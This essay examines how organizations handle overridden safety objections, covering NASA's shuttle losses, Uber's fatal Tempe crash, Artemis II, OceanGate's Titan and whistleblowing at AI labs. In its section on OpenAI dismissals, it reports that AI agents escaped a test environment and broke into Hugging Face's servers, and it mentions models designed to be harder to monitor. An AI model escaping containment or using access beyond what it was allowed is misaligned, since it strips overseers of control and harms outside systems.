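After the cold launch of January 1985, blackened grease between the rings at first looked like a strong warning. Engineers then reasoned that the damage to the first ring was within their experience, that the second ring was unharmed, and that Florida was unlikely to be so cold again. Collecting better temperature data remained a low priority. In the month before Challenger's last launch, NASA marked the joint problem as closed in its tracking system.

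The foam that fatally damaged Columbia came from the bipod ramp, a wedge of insulation where struts joined the orbiter to its fuel tank. Foam had come off the left ramp on about 10% of the flights for which NASA had usable pictures. Until October 2002, managers classified each known case as an in-flight anomaly. That month, the largest piece so far hit a booster, and managers gave the case a lower status. They set the deadline for corrective action after the next flight, then postponed it until after Columbia's. Nobody tested what such a piece would do to the front edge of a wing.

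Feynman had compared flying with known faults to playing Russian roulette. The board thought this was fair only in hindsight, because someone playing Russian roulette knows he may be about to die. NASA's staff looked at each incident separately, and several trouble-free launches usually followed each one. They did stop launching, sometimes for months, when they found faulty wiring or cracks in a part whose failure could clearly end a mission. But they had put the rings and the foam in the wrong category, and an engineer who worried about foam in 2003 had to argue against years of signed decisions.

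Engineers can't treat every surprise as an emergency, though, because any complicated machine does unexpected things, and part of their job is finding out which are harmless. It becomes normalization when they accept a surprise without finding its cause and working out how bad the problem could get. The board wrote that with both rings and foam, engineers "understood what was happening, but they never understood why". Without knowing why, they could not tell whether the next piece of foam would be twice as big.

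### Why a lucky escape makes people bolder

In the first study in Dillon and Tinsley's *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), students, NASA employees and contractors rated a fictional project manager whose decisions led to a successful space mission, a failed one, or a near miss that only luck had saved. They rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both clearly above the manager whose mission failed.

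Dillon and Tinsley also ran experiments on what people do after a near miss. Students decided each day how to operate a simulated planetary rover, and their payoffs depended on the results. Driving in bad conditions could wreck the wheels. Everyone saw the same data on failures, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group was more likely to choose the riskier option.

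Dillon and Tinsley found that people who knew about near misses felt safer but had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. This didn't fit well with the explanation that they were learning sensibly from experience, as they might if a rover survived several storms and so seemed sturdier than its designers thought. A manager may therefore say "2%" both before and after a near miss and still take more risk the second time. A firm can guard against this by setting the highest acceptable risk before the first attempt and using the same limit for the next one.

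The experiments show a tendency but don't measure how strong it is in a real control room. A student who wrecks a simulated rover loses very little, and the NASA staff were only judging a manager on paper. Still, their ratings suggest that working with real spacecraft is not enough to remove the bias.

How people describe a near miss also affects how they respond to it. *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) quotes later research by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin on hazards such as hurricanes. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took more risk. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened had the opposite effect. "Foam hit the booster and caused no serious harm" and "a large piece of foam came off and happened to miss the orbiter" describe the same launch, but the second description is more likely to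 get the foam fixed.

An article from AIHA, an association of workplace health and safety specialists, argues that most people see near misses as false alarms, and that safety professionals are almost alone in routinely seeing them as warnings. If so, a firm's safety staff should write the first account of a near miss, before the project team writes one that everyone comes to accept.

### Uber's self-driving cars

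In early 2018 Uber was testing self-driving cars on public roads, with an employee at the wheel to take over when the software made a mistake. On March 13 Robbie Miller, a manager in the testing operations group, e-mailed the head of the self-driving unit, its vice president of software and five other executives and lawyers. The Information published the e-mail that December and, according to Gizmodo, had checked Miller's claims with 15 former and five current employees.

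Miller wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage". A car had been damaged nearly every other day in February, and the fleet hit something about every 15,000 miles. Smart Cities Dive reported from the same e-mail that backup drivers had to take control every one to three miles. Miller thought that several of these drivers were badly trained or vetted, and that Uber rarely fired anyone for repeated mistakes.

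The e-mail also suggests that Uber's staff had grown used to these incidents. After a car nearly caused a crash in November 2017, Miller wrote a report and urged the team to investigate. Packt's *Uber manager warned the leadership team of the inadequacy of safety procedures* (2018) reports that he was told "incidents like that happen all of the time". Another car drove several meters along a sidewalk, and he said his colleagues essentially ignored it until he spoke up. Miller had previously worked on Google's self-driving car project, now Waymo, and would not have been surprised if the same incident had grounded the whole fleet there for weeks.

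He asked for two people in every car, one to watch the road and one to monitor the software. He wanted everyone on the project to be able to ground the fleet, and he suspected that Uber could cut the number of cars by 85% without slowing development.

The executives didn't reply to Miller's e-mail, though his boss told him that the team would look into it. It isn't clear whether the executives had decided to carry on or just hadn't dealt with the e-mail yet. Either way, the cars stayed on the road until somebody decided to take them off.

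#### The crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, five days after the e-mail, one of Uber's cars killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

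The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, it ignored her earlier positions, so it never predicted that she would cross in front of the car. Uber's developers had not programmed it to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks, although the company trained its backup drivers to watch for them.

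With 1.2 seconds left, the software detected an imminent collision. Developers had built in a one-second delay before hard braking because false alarms were common and the driver might want to take over. They had also designed the system not to brake hard if it could no longer prevent a crash, even though braking would have made the impact less severe. The remaining safeguard was the driver, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

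The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment and poor driver supervision, and traced both to an inadequate safety culture. Other contributing factors were Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgment.

Uber had removed several protections, each for a plausible reason. The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber turned it off whenever its software was driving because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its system on, and the car avoided Herzberg in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. In the fall of 2017, Uber had also cut the number of employees in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars. Supervisors could have watched video from inside the cars but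 rarely did, even though their few checks over about ten months had caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rules. Investigators found no sign that anybody had reviewed this driver's video.

Any one of these decisions might have been tolerable if the other protections had been working. Uber relied on an alert driver to make up for the missing automatic braking, but had removed the colleague who might have kept her alert. The NTSB also notes that people get worse at monitoring an automated system as it becomes more reliable, because they rarely see it fail. The driver had completed this route 73 times with the software in control.

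Uber's fleet had driven the 11.2-mile loop about 50,000 times, or about 560,000 miles, which was too short a distance for an absence of deaths to show that the cars were safe. US traffic kills a little over one person per 100 million miles, so even cars 100 times as deadly would have had a slightly better than even chance of driving that far without killing anyone. The fleet's collisions, one every 15,000 miles, were much better evidence of how safe the cars were.

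Miller didn't predict this particular crash in his e-mail, and nobody knows whether a second employee in the car would have prevented it. Uber could have parked the cars, as it did the day after Herzberg died, though it could not have retrained its drivers in five days. If Miller was right that Uber would have learned just as fast with a much smaller fleet, most of that week's driving brought it almost no benefit, so even a small chance that he was right about the danger was enough reason to stop.

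#### What Uber changed

Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. Each car now carried two employees, and a camera system sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. Developers removed the one-second delay and changed the software to account for people crossing in the middle of a block. In Uber's own simulation of the Tempe crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision.

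The company also set up a safety department separate from the development team and let any employee ask for testing to stop over a safety concern. Uber told Fortune that its safety review had included the points in Miller's e-mail (Corbett, 2018, *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*). Uber did much of what he had asked for within nine months, so those requests were practical.

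### Artemis II's heat shield

In April 2026, NASA sent four astronauts around the moon on Artemis II, although outside experts had criticized the heat shield on their Orion capsule. They came back safely, but judging the objection by that outcome requires some care.

The heat shield is supposed to char as it protects the capsule, but on Artemis I, an uncrewed flight in late 2022, charred material broke away in more than 100 places. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024) reported that engineers were considering either a new shield design or a different reentry path. It also described unexpected melting in the bolts that join the capsule to its service module. NASA slightly changed the bolt design and added insulation to address the melting.

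Engineers eventually concluded that the shield's material, Avcoat, had cracked because it was not permeable enough to let gas escape, and pressure had built up inside. More permeable parts of the Artemis I shield had not lost material in the same way. NASA had already built the Artemis II shield, which was even less permeable than the first, according to National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test*. NASA decided to keep the shield and bring the capsule in at a steeper angle, so it would spend less time in the conditions that had caused the cracking.

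Critics such as Charles Camarda, a former astronaut who had researched heat shields, doubted that NASA understood the cracking well enough to trust this solution with a crew. Isaacman, by then NASA's administrator, reviewed the question and approved the flight. Behind the Black's *Isaacman okays flying Artemis-2 manned, despite heat shield questions* describes tests that engineers called "What if we're wrong". The engineers assumed that large pieces of the shield had come off completely, and exposed the material underneath to intense heat for up to ten minutes. They concluded that the capsule's structure would hold. This was probably the best part of NASA's case, because it didn't require the critics to be wrong about the shield.

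The flight director described the Orion capsule's return as "13 minutes of things that have to go right" (Gioino, 2026, *It's 13 minutes of things that have to go right*). The capsule splashed down on April 10, and NASA found in a first inspection that the heat shield had performed consistently with its ground tests. By late summer, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel had seen the detailed data. Panel member Paul Hill called the shield's condition "highly satisfying" and counted about nine places where charred material had come off (*It turns out that Orion's much-maligned heat shield performed really well*, 2026).

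Like any single safe flight, the astronauts' survival is weak evidence against the critics. The drop from more than 100 damaged places to about nine is much stronger evidence. If NASA had been wrong about why the material cracked, a less permeable shield should have done about as badly as the first one, or worse. It did far better, as NASA's explanation implied.

The result doesn't show how likely a rare and much worse failure was, or that the critics were unreasonable before the flight. It also applies only to the steeper return. According to Hill, that return cut the distance Orion can travel after reaching the atmosphere from 4,800 nautical miles to 1,775, which leaves fewer places to land if the weather turns bad.

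From Artemis III onward, NASA plans to use a more permeable version of Avcoat that should lose no charred material. Unlike with foam, managers are not treating the damage, which occurred in nine places, as the new standard. If the new material is late and somebody proposes flying the old shield again because it worked last time, they should have to make the whole case again.

### What to keep after an override

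A leader who overrules an objection can make it easier to notice later if the objector was right. She needs to do most of this when she makes the decision, before the result changes how everyone remembers the argument.

Suppose the bus-battery company decides to deliver its packs in June, before its engineers have finished the fire tests, because the city's old buses keep breaking down. The company could keep a one-page record like this:

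| What to keep | Example |
|---|---|
| Reason | Old buses are stranding passengers. The engineer puts the chance of a dangerous fault at 5%, and the head of production puts it at 0.5%. |
| Owner | The head of production, by name |
| Added protections | Buses charge outdoors and only to 80%. An alarm warns the driver if a cell overheats. |
| Reopening conditions | A cell above 60°C, a swollen pack, or the loss of any protection |
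| Review date | September 1, when the fire tests should be complete. Without a review, the buses stop. |

The written reason for overruling an objection should include the risk estimates made at the time, because people forget how uncertain they were. After two months without a fire, the head of production may sincerely remember that everyone thought the risk was tiny.

The record should name one accountable person. Before each shuttle flight, all the responsible managers signed to confirm that it was ready, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that this in effect made no one accountable.

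An override may be acceptable only because of the protections that come with it. With a benefit of 1 and a loss of 99, the company should not go ahead if the risk is above 1%, so the engineer's estimate of 5% would rule out going ahead in June. If charging outdoors and the alarm cut the average loss from 99 to 9, the limit rises to 10%, and the company can go ahead even if her estimate is right. But if a depot moves its buses indoors for the winter, the limit may fall back toward 1%. Losing a protection should therefore reopen the decision automatically. Under such a rule, Uber would have had to reconsider whether it was safe to drive without Volvo's automatic braking once there was only one person in the car.

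A good condition for reopening the decision is an event that is much more likely to happen if the objector is right than if she is wrong. She is usually the best person to suggest one, since she knows what the fault would look like early on. Suppose she objects that a battery could catch fire. Reopening the decision after any battery problem would be too broad a condition, because batteries without the fault have problems too, and people would stop taking the alarms seriously after several false ones. Waiting for a fire would be too narrow, because the review would come too late to prevent it.

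When the condition occurs, the work should stop until someone other than the owner has reviewed the decision. The owner also shouldn't be able to loosen the condition alone. Otherwise, when a cell reaches 63°C and nothing burns, he may well decide that the limit should have been 65°C.

Permission to proceed should expire if the review isn't held by its due date, because people postpone reviews when they are busy. NASA had a deadline for dealing with the foam and moved it past Columbia's launch. If permission to run the buses expires on September 1, postponing the review means parking them, so the head of production has a strong reason to hold the review on time.

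These rules also help the leader because they set a point at which the dispute ends. If the packs pass the fire tests and none of the conditions has occurred, the company can close the objection, and the engineer needs new evidence to reopen it.

Someone other than the objector should also watch for the conditions for reopening the decision. Miller sent his e-mail shortly before leaving Uber for another job, so he would not have been there to follow up on it.

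## Retaliation, resignation and reporting outside the firm

An engineer whose firm overrides her safety objection can drop the matter, refuse to take part, resign, or report the problem outside the firm. If she keeps pressing, the firm may fire her. Robbie Miller had little to lose at Uber because he was already leaving, but most objectors want to keep their jobs. Their colleagues watch what happens to objectors before deciding whether to object to the next plan.

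### David Lochridge and the Titan

OceanGate, a company in Everett, Washington, built a submersible called Titan to take paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic, about 3,800 meters down. Its hull was mostly carbon fiber, an unusual material for such depths. David Lochridge, an experienced submersible pilot, became the company's director of marine operations in 2016 and was responsible for the safety of crews and customers.

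According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025), Lochridge inspected the first Titan and, on January 18, 2018, handed in a report on 26 components that needed repair or further attention. He did not want anyone to use the submersible until OceanGate had dealt with them. The next day he argued for more hull tests in a two-hour meeting with Stockton Rush, the chief executive. Rush said the company had hired Lochridge for his careful approach to safety, but that this approach was now "fundamentally opposite" to the one he wanted. OceanGate fired Lochridge four days later and never formally answered his report.

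In February Lochridge complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace-safety agency, which handles complaints from seamen whose employers punish them for reporting safety problems. In June OceanGate sued him, partly for giving OSHA confidential information. The OSHA investigator later called the lawsuit "a big red flag", because companies use such suits to frighten people out of complaining. Most states have laws against these suits, but Washington's supreme court had struck down its law in 2015, and legislators didn't replace it until 2021. The investigator also had a large backlog, and OSHA never began its investigation. In December Lochridge withdrew the complaint because he and his wife wanted the ordeal to end.

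The day before he withdrew it, Rush had taken Titan down to 3,939 meters alone, and OceanGate announced that the dive had completely validated the hull. Less than six months later, a pilot found a crack about four feet long in the hull. OceanGate built a new hull, which imploded on June 18, 2023, on the way down to the Titanic, killing Rush and the four other people on board.

Lochridge's report was about the first hull, so it did not predict the implosion. But the new hull was also carbon fiber, and OceanGate began taking people to the Titanic in it after only 11 test dives, none deeper than 170 meters. Lochridge had objected to this kind of shortcut. Michigan Public (2025) reported his testimony that it was "inevitable" that something would happen. He said this after the accident, but he had put his concerns in writing five years before it, and the first hull, which he had wanted to test,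 did crack.

The Coast Guard listed OceanGate's firings, and the threat of more, among the main causes of the disaster. It also blamed regulators for missing the chance to investigate early, which might have led OceanGate to follow the rules or give up its Titanic plans. OSHA had tried to tell the Coast Guard about Lochridge's complaint 20 days after he filed it, but the investigator e-mailed someone who no longer monitored such cases, and the message never arrived. Lochridge did not contact the Coast Guard himself.

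Even a prompt OSHA investigation would have determined only whether OceanGate had punished Lochridge illegally and what it owed him. Somebody else would still have had to examine the hull. An agency that receives a retaliation complaint should therefore refer the safety concern to someone who can investigate it before deciding whether the employee deserves compensation.

OSHA now sends these complaints to a shared Coast Guard mailbox that on-duty staff monitor full time. The investigators also recommended a formal agreement between the two agencies, including procedures for when the Coast Guard has to step in immediately while OSHA's case is still open.

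### What colleagues learn from a firing

The U.S. Coast Guard concluded that Lochridge's dismissal signaled to the remaining senior staff that they should keep opposing views to themselves. OceanGate's safety manual encouraged people to raise concerns, but the dismissal was better evidence of what the company wanted. In 2022 a contractor raised several concerns, including a loud bang that passengers had heard inside Titan. An OceanGate director told her that she had a bad attitude and lacked "an explorer mindset", and the company sent her home before her contract ended.

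Investigators gathered these accounts after five deaths, when witnesses had good reason to explain why they hadn't done more. Some people also kept objecting. In spring 2019 the director of engineering refused to approve Titanic dives in the first hull because it was flexing too much and its sensors had given worrying readings. He got Rush to schedule more test dives, and the pilot found the crack while inspecting Titan in the Bahamas that May. OceanGate fired the director in July, which removed someone who could say no, whether or not it also frightened other staff. In 2023 his old post was vacant, and the Coast Guard found that the remaining staff lacked the seniority to challenge Rush.

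Even a modest drop in people's willingness to speak can change whether a firm should go ahead with a plan. In the earlier example, a plan had only a 0.45% chance of being dangerous if careful staff didn't object. Suppose that after a colleague's dismissal the same staff object half as often, to 40% of dangerous plans and 5% of safe ones. The chance of danger when nobody objects then rises to about 1.3%, which is above the bus-battery company's threshold of 1%, so the firm can no longer go ahead on the grounds that nobody objected.

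Whether staff keep raising concerns after a colleague is dismissed depends on why they believe it happened, even if they are wrong. A firm that fires someone for a good reason but keeps the reason secret may lose as much information as one that retaliates.

### The right to warn

Some AI staff have also had a financial reason to stay quiet after leaving. In 2024, OpenAI wanted departing employees to promise never to criticize it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign, which put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Until then, outsiders could learn almost nothing from other former employees' silence, because they couldn't tell whether those people were content or had signed. Kokotajlo's refusal also made his warning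 more credible, since few people would risk that much money for a worry they didn't really have.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". About half of them signed anonymously. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. They also said that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, but many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked labs not to retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed".

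OpenAI replied that it agreed on the need for rigorous debate, and pointed to its anonymous hotline and a safety committee led by board members and company safety leaders (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*). A hotline is useful, but complaints made through it still go to the company. The signatories were asking what employees may do when the company has heard their concerns and they still think the public is in danger.

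### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. About two months later the company fired three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on its own investigation of the break-in.

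OpenAI accused the three safety researchers it fired of a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company did not say publicly what the three had done. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI told Fortune of a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, and did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face.

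The researchers answered in their own posts and in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, says the company told him, though never in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job", he wrote.

Mikita Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, meaning that people can still follow a model's reasoning and notice signs of misbehavior. According to the letter, he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Jasmine Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she had asked the IT department to remove her access, that the department failed to do so, and that she reported the problem within minutes of accidentally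 opening a sensitive message. All three deny being the source of a leak to The Information about new model designs that would be harder to monitor.

The researchers write that they followed the "working norms of the time", and that OpenAI was still developing its policies as the Hugging Face investigation went on. OpenAI says that it had clear policies. Outsiders can't settle this, but both sides could be telling the truth if the researchers did what everyone around them was doing and broke the written rules in the process. People often do this, especially in an unprecedented emergency.

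A lab with dangerous secrets has to be able to enforce its rules, including by firing people. But if it starts firing people for breaking a rule it had neglected, other employees have to guess which of their own habits could get them fired. Korbak and colleagues, who were themselves dismissed, warn of this and say that people still at the lab are already afraid to speak. They are not neutral about their own dismissal, and they don't say how many employees are afraid. The fear is still easy to believe, because two of the three people dismissed had jobs that required them to talk to outsiders about safety.

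OpenAI has some reason to be vague, since describing mishandled information could reveal more of it. It could still publish the rules it says the researchers broke, and have its board's safety committee examine the evidence and hear from the three researchers. Their letter also asks OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations, which it could do even if all three did break its rules.

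### Leaving or staying

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned. Robinson called the company's culture "broken", and OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when needed (Digital Market Reports, 2026, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*). On October 8, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who had endorsed the Right to Warn letter, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

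A public resignation can reach people whom an internal memo can't. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites a Semafor report in which people involved in the talks said that senators from both parties began working on an AI safety bill largely because of Coxon's departure. The senators may not pass a bill.

Someone who stays may also lend credibility to decisions she can't affect. OceanGate's board included a retired Coast Guard admiral who told investigators he had no background in marine safety. The U.S. Coast Guard concluded that the board served mainly to add credibility to the company, while CEO Stockton Rush decided everything. A respected safety team could serve the same purpose at a lab whose leaders ignore it.

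When people resign over safety, the organization loses those most likely to object to the next dangerous plan. The economist Albert Hirschman argued more generally in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that an organization loses its best critics when the members who care most about quality leave first. OceanGate's director of engineering got his extra test dives in 2019 because he was still there to refuse his approval. The three dismissed OpenAI researchers urged their friends at the company to stay vigilant and keep holding it to its mission, even though the researchers had more reason than most to tell them to leave.

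Whether to resign also depends on how dangerous the present work is. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated a more than 10% chance of human extinction from AI within a decade, but judged current models to be low-risk. Someone who holds both views can reasonably stay for now and leave later.

Leaving quietly is probably the weakest choice. OceanGate's last director of engineering left in early 2023 and later testified that the company had been compromising safety "way too much". The company lost a critic, but the customers who boarded Titan that June learned nothing from his departure.

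An engineer who stays should decide in advance what would make her reconsider. She could write down that she will resign if the lab releases a model despite an unanswered safety objection, or stops showing her the test results. Otherwise she may get used to one compromise after another, as NASA's engineers got used to damaged seals.

### What the law protects

Most US law protects private employees only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written for the state's governor, gives an example of what these protections miss. A company that releases a model without following its own safety policy may put the public at risk without breaking any law.

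| Rules | Who can use them | What they can report | What is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal law now | Private staff, under a patchwork of separate laws | Mostly specific kinds of wrongdoing | Most AI dangers that break no law |
| California's SB 53 | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious AI incidents | A danger of catastrophe, or a breach of SB 53 | Smaller dangers, other staff, contractors |
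| EU rules | Employees, contractors, former staff and others who learn of a breach through work | Breaches of the AI Act | Dangers the Act doesn't cover |
| Grassley bill, not yet law | AI employees, plus contractors in one version | Lawbreaking, or a "substantial and specific" danger | Vague or minor dangers |

California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, protects employees who raise concerns with the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to investigate. For a danger that breaks no law, the employee must have reasonable cause to fear a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

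SB 53 closes the gap that Bommasani and colleagues described, at least for the largest developers. They now have to publish a safety policy and follow it, so ignoring the policy is a breach that staff can report. But the law doesn't cover an engineer who trains models and notices a danger if managing such risks isn't part of her job. She has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking.

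The EU's AI Act builds on an older directive that protects whistleblowers in many fields. Staff can go to the authorities without first complaining to the company. They can go public if the authorities don't act in time, or if the danger to the public is imminent. The Act also requires companies with the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring a danger can itself be a breach even if no rule mentions that danger. But the Act exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market, so it may not cover a danger that exists only inside the lab.

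The US has no general federal law protecting private-sector whistleblowers. Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger protection, imagine an OpenAI employee who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in and warned a government body. It is unclear whether existing law would have protected her.

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect an engineer who reports a danger to public health, public safety or national security if she reasonably believes it is "substantial and specific". Federal employees have had protection under that standard for decades. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress has to pass, and extended it to cover contractors. A broader bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, has its own whistleblower protections. All three were still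 proposals as of August 2026.

In October three House members introduced another bill to protect people who disclose wrongdoing at companies under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction (Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026)). It would cover current and former workplaces, so it could help people who have already resigned.

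An employee with legal protection still faces the question of why the company fired her. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee. She denies the accusation, and almost nobody outside the company can tell who is right.

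When motives are this hard to see, the outcome often depends on who has the burden of proof. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, the law Congress passed after the Enron fraud, an employee only has to show that her report contributed to the firing. The employer must then present clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. SB 53 has a similar rule. This seems fair, because the company has the records and knows why it acted.

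### Secrets and trust

The usual argument against protecting disclosure is that AI labs have secrets worth keeping. A researcher may know how to get a model to help with a cyberattack, or how to train a stronger model, and criminals or rival companies could use either if she published it. Free disclosure could also make a lab less safe internally, because executives will tell the safety team less if they think any worried employee might go to the press. OpenAI had a point when it said its work requires a high degree of trust.

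Most of this harm comes from publication, though, and a report doesn't have to be public. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model will cause a loss of 99, and that reporting it, publicly or confidentially, would have an even chance of preventing the loss. Reporting would then prevent a loss of about 5 on average (0.1 × 0.5 × 99). If going public would give away secrets worth 20, she should do it only if she thinks the loss is more than about 40% likely. If a confidential report takes only 0.5 worth of officials' time, it is worth making at anything above about 1%. A good confidential route therefore lets people raise early, uncertain worries that would be reckless to publish.

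Bommasani and colleagues think that companies can disclose sensitive commercial information to the government at little risk if the government keeps it secure. They also think that general facts about a model's risks can usually be public, while details of a specific weakness should go first to the people who can fix it. The same division would work for whistleblowers. An employee could tell the public that her lab had skipped a test without explaining how to exploit the flaw the test would have found.

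Since 2016 a federal law, the Defend Trade Secrets Act, has let people disclose trade secrets in confidence to the government or a lawyer to report suspected lawbreaking. Congress could extend this protection to reports of substantial and specific dangers, and make clear that an employment contract can't override it. A company could then no longer sue an employee for what he told a safety agency, as OceanGate did.

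Many confidential reports will be mistaken, just as most objections are, even those from careful engineers. Protecting anyone who reasonably believes their report is true covers honest mistakes but not fabrications. An official who finds nothing wrong can close the case without damaging the company's reputation.

Reporting outside the firm helps only if the office that receives the report can act on it. The office needs staff who understand AI, a deadline for replying and the power to inspect the model. It should also be somewhat independent of the lab's customers. A government that wants the model for its own military or intelligence agencies may be as eager to proceed as the lab's executives, so an employee should be able to choose between at least two offices, such as a regulator and a legislative committee.

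## How AI labs have set up decisions on training and release

An engineer at an AI lab has less reason to go to a regulator or the press if someone inside the lab has to answer her objection and can act on it. Whether the lab has such a person depends partly on its published safety policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with such a policy, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These policies typically set *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. One threshold might be the ability to help a beginner make a known biological weapon.

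### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers risks of *severe harm*, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks three AI abilities that could lead to such harm: helping with biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research.

Before OpenAI releases a model, staff run automated tests and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from across the company. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs closer testing. If it has crossed one, staff list the ways it could cause severe harm, the protections against each, and the risk that remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or recommend stronger safeguards.

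The group may recommend release only if it is confident that the safeguards are good enough, which puts the burden of proof on the people who want to release. But this rule applies only to the group's advice. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. He can also decide without the group, which in the framework's wording has no ability to "filibuster". He decides how much money goes into safeguards, picks the group's chair, and appoints its members for one-year terms, so a member who objects too often can be removed within a year by not being reappointed.

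OpenAI has a reason for the filibuster clause, since an advisory group with no deadline could block a release by never finishing its review. Sending the case to the board after a deadline would solve that problem without letting the chief executive skip the advice.

Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, unless the information is highly sensitive. They can also report a suspected breach of the framework or a concern about how OpenAI is applying it, and the company promises to track and investigate reported breaches. This process works better for an engineer who thinks someone broke the rules than for one who thinks everyone followed them and reached the wrong answer. The framework doesn't entitle an engineer who disagrees to a written reply, whereas at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, disagreement alone is enough to start a formal procedure.

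She may also have trouble finding out what the procedures are. *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, from April 2025, quotes a former employee who called the details of OpenAI's safety procedures "very siloed".

A duty to reply would have mattered in 2026. Two OpenAI employees e-mailed top executives to warn that security was too weak, months before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The executives told them that testing had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. A written answer would have had to address whether the security was adequate, which the executives' response did not.

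The framework requires a halt in one case. If a model reaches a "Critical" level, for instance by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In April 2025 it had not yet specified any, and expected to do so before a model reached that level. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that in August 2026, with a model near the Critical level for cyberattacks, OpenAI admitted that its rulebook was outdated and said it was rewriting it. That is a bad time to write such rules, because everyone writing them knows which expensive training run depends on the result.

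#### The framework written for regulators

In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with California and EU law. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, calls it a watered-down version of the older framework. The new document largely applies to models already released, and under it OpenAI "may" seek outside input.

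This criticism seems somewhat too harsh. The new framework's threshold is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, far below thousands of deaths. The older promise of outside testing was also weak, since it applied only if OpenAI thought a release warranted it and testers were available. And OpenAI faces penalties under California's SB 53 if it breaks the new framework, while the old one is voluntary.

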